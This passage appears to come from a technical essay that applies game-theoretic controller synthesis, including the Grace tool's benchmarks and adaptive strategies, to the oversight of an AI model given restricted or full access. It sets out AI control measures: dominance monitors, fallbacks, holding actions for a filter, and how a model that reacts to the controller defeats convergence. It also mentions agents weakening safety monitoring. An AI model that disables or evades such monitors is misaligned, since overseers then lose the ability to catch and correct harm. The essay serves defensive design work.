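In the paper's main example, the controller shows heads or tails in each round. The environment sees this choice and then shows a side of its own coin or withdraws from the round. The assumptions are that the environment shows heads infinitely often and tails infinitely often. The guarantees are infinitely many matches on heads and infinitely many on tails.

An ordinary winning controller shows heads until the environment does, then tails until the environment does, and so on. If the environment stops showing heads for good, this controller eventually shows heads forever and never gets another match. It still satisfies the specification, because an assumption has failed. The library contains a better strategy for this environment: keep showing tails, and match on tails infinitely often.

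Suppose by step 193 the score is 1 for tails and 0 for heads. The subtracted term 1/ln(196) is about 0.19, so the set containing only tails has u = 0.81 and weight 9.56. The set containing both sides has u = −0.19 and weight 0.68. The other two sets have weight 0. The controller therefore uses the tails strategy with probability 93%.

### The convergence theorem and the Grace tool

The theorem requires the environment to be non-adversarial, which Krishna and colleagues define by two conditions:

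- The set of assumptions that the environment meets infinitely often is the same whichever gracious strategy the controller uses.
- Against each controller strategy, the waiting time between occurrences of each of these assumptions has a fixed bound.

Under these conditions, with probability 1, the adaptive controller satisfies the full specification and always leaves the environment able to meet every assumption. The probability that it uses the right library strategy tends to 1. No other gracious controller dominates the adaptive one in the part of the graph where the play settles.

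The proof has to deal with a circular dependence, because the scores affect the controller's choices, which affect the play and hence the scores. Krishna and colleagues show that, however the scores move, for any number n the controller will infinitely often use one library strategy for n steps in a row. These stretches give the environment time to meet its assumptions.

The phrase "where the play settles" is an important limit on the theorem. In another of their examples, the controller's first move can lead to a region where it achieves no guarantee if the environment meets only one assumption, although a different first move would have secured a guarantee. The theorem allows this mistake because the controller can't undo it.

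Krishna and colleagues tested their prototype, Grace, on 12 small benchmarks with graphs of 12 to 54 states. The baseline combined obliging games with an older method for robust strategies. Grace finished every benchmark and was faster than the baseline on eight.

| Benchmark | Assumptions and guarantees | Grace | Baseline | Steps to identify the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 2 and 2 | 6.6 s | 1.4 s | 193 |
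| Lift | 2 and 2 | 6.3 s | 2.4 s | 97 |
| Lift | 3 and 3 | 275 s | 390 s | 198 |
| Scheduler | 2 and 2 | 7.0 s | 13.4 s | 124 |
| Scheduler | 3 and 3 | 2,787 s | over 3,600 s | 274 |

The baseline also solves a harder problem, since it doesn't tolerate early mistakes or assume a non-adversarial environment. Even Grace took 44 times as long when the lift example went from two to three assumptions and guarantees.

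The last column gives the average number of steps until the probability of the right strategy exceeds 99% and stays there. These figures can't come from the published formulas. At step 193 of matching pennies, the formulas allow a probability of at most 93%, as calculated above, and reaching 99% would take more than 10^20 steps. The paper mentions that the prototype clips scores close to 0 and 1, so the prototype may limit the weights differently. The convergence theorem is unaffected, but the measured speeds don't apply to the algorithm as published.

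### When the model reacts to the controller

A model breaks the first condition if its behavior depends on what the controller does. Krishna and colleagues give the example of an opponent in matching pennies that always shows the opposite side. If the controller settled on one side, this opponent would show only the other, and the weights would move the controller to the side the opponent was showing. With probability 1, the adaptive controller therefore shows both sides infinitely often. The opponent then meets both assumptions, but the pennies never match, so the controller violates its specification.

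The ordinary winning controller satisfies the specification against the same opponent, because it keeps showing heads, the opponent never does, and an assumption fails. A controller that adapts can therefore lose a game that it could have won against any opponent.

Some language models react in this way, as Affonso found in repeated games. Rational synthesis depends on such reactions, so a designer who relies on incentives can't also rely on this convergence theorem.

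Some protection remains when the condition fails. The play never leaves the winning region, whatever the model does. The specification depends only on what happens infinitely often, so the controller can switch to an ordinary winning strategy at any time and still satisfy it. The published algorithm never makes this switch permanently, but a designer can add a counter that does:

1. Record a strike whenever the environment has met every assumption 100 times since the controller last completed a full set of guarantees, then restart the count.
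2. After ten strikes, switch permanently to the ordinary winning strategy.

If the switch never happens, either the environment eventually stops meeting some assumption or the controller keeps completing full sets of guarantees. The specification holds in both cases, and also after a switch. An environment that shows only tails soon stops causing strikes, so the controller can usually keep adapting to it.

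The second condition can also fail when the model is not hostile. A model that completes its tasks at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies GF d2, but with λ = 0.9 the score falls closer to 0 in each successive gap between completions.

Adaptive strategies can't make full access safe in the delegation game. If GF d2 is an assumption, no controller can keep it possible after every history, so the winning region is empty and the method produces no strategy.

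### A monitor for dominated moves

Another monitor, based on the assume-admissible rule, flags any move by the model that lowers the value of the model's own position. *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas, 2013) proves that for objectives such as GF d2, this value depends only on the current state. The designer can therefore compute a table of values in advance, and the monitor compares the entries for the states before and after each of the model's moves. It ignores drops caused by other players.

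This test is complete for a safety objective, because a strategy for such an objective is admissible exactly when it never lowers the player's value. The test is incomplete for GF d2, because the condition on help positions concerns what happens infinitely often, so a violation can't be detected from a finite log.

If the designer supposes that the model in the delegation game is a worker, the monitor flags only the move to b, when the harm has already happened. Other graphs have the same problem whenever a value drops from 0 to −1, because a value of −1 never rises again. A drop from 1 to 0 can give a more useful warning, since the model has given up guaranteed success but may still succeed with help. For example, if the designer supposes that the model is a harm-seeker, completing a full-access task causes such a drop and does no damage.

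### Making the fallback available in time

A fallback needs a goal that the controller can still enforce against any model. In the delegation game this goal is G not-b, and the fallback is to grant only restricted access. The fallback works from c, m1, d1 and d2 but not from b, and at m2 its success depends on the model's next move.

If the fallback goal is a safety property, the controller can follow any cooperative strategy that stays in states from which it can enforce that goal. The model can't force the play out of these states, because a state from which it could do so would not be winning for the controller. The fallback is therefore still available when the monitor reports a violation. Once the controller moves outside this set, the model has a strategy that defeats the fallback goal, because the game is determined, and at m2 this takes one move.

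A designer can therefore assume cooperation on moves the controller can recover from, but should treat the environment as hostile on irreversible ones. For A′, the designer can assume that the model will work rather than idle, because the controller can respond to idling later, but should not assume that the model will refrain from b. Whether a move is reversible depends on the fallback goal and on the world as well as the graph. A leak of stolen data may lead back to c in the graph, but nobody can make the data secret again.

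The designer can sometimes make a harmful move reversible, for example by having the system hold every full-access action until the filter has checked it, so that the controller can reject it and return to c. The controller can then grant full access every time and still enforce G not-b, while d2 remains possible. A worker could still succeed after a rejection, so the dominance monitor wouldn't flag a harmful proposal, and the filter has to detect the harm itself.

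| Controller | Model that always works | Model that always idles | Harm-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| always restricted access | only restricted tasks | no work | no harm |
| full access until the first harm, then restricted | full-access tasks | no work | permanent harm before the fallback starts |
| full access with held actions | full-access tasks | no work | no harm, if the filter recognizes it |

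Physical control systems use a similar arrangement. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that a system stays in its safe set after a monitor detects a violation, if fallback control first brings it to a recovered state. The paper also has to allow for sensor uncertainty, which is a similar difficulty to a filter misclassifying a model's actions.

A fallback is less demanding than a controller that achieves the whole goal against any model. Brenguier and colleagues call solutions "extremely robust" when every player can achieve its whole goal whatever the others do, but note that such solutions often don't exist. In the delegation game, the fallback drops the requirement GF d2.

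The monitor also needs protection. If the model disables it, as OpenAI's agents did when they weakened the company's safety monitoring, later violations no longer trigger the fallback. A designer should therefore treat any move that could disable the monitor as irreversible, even if an engineer could switch it back on.
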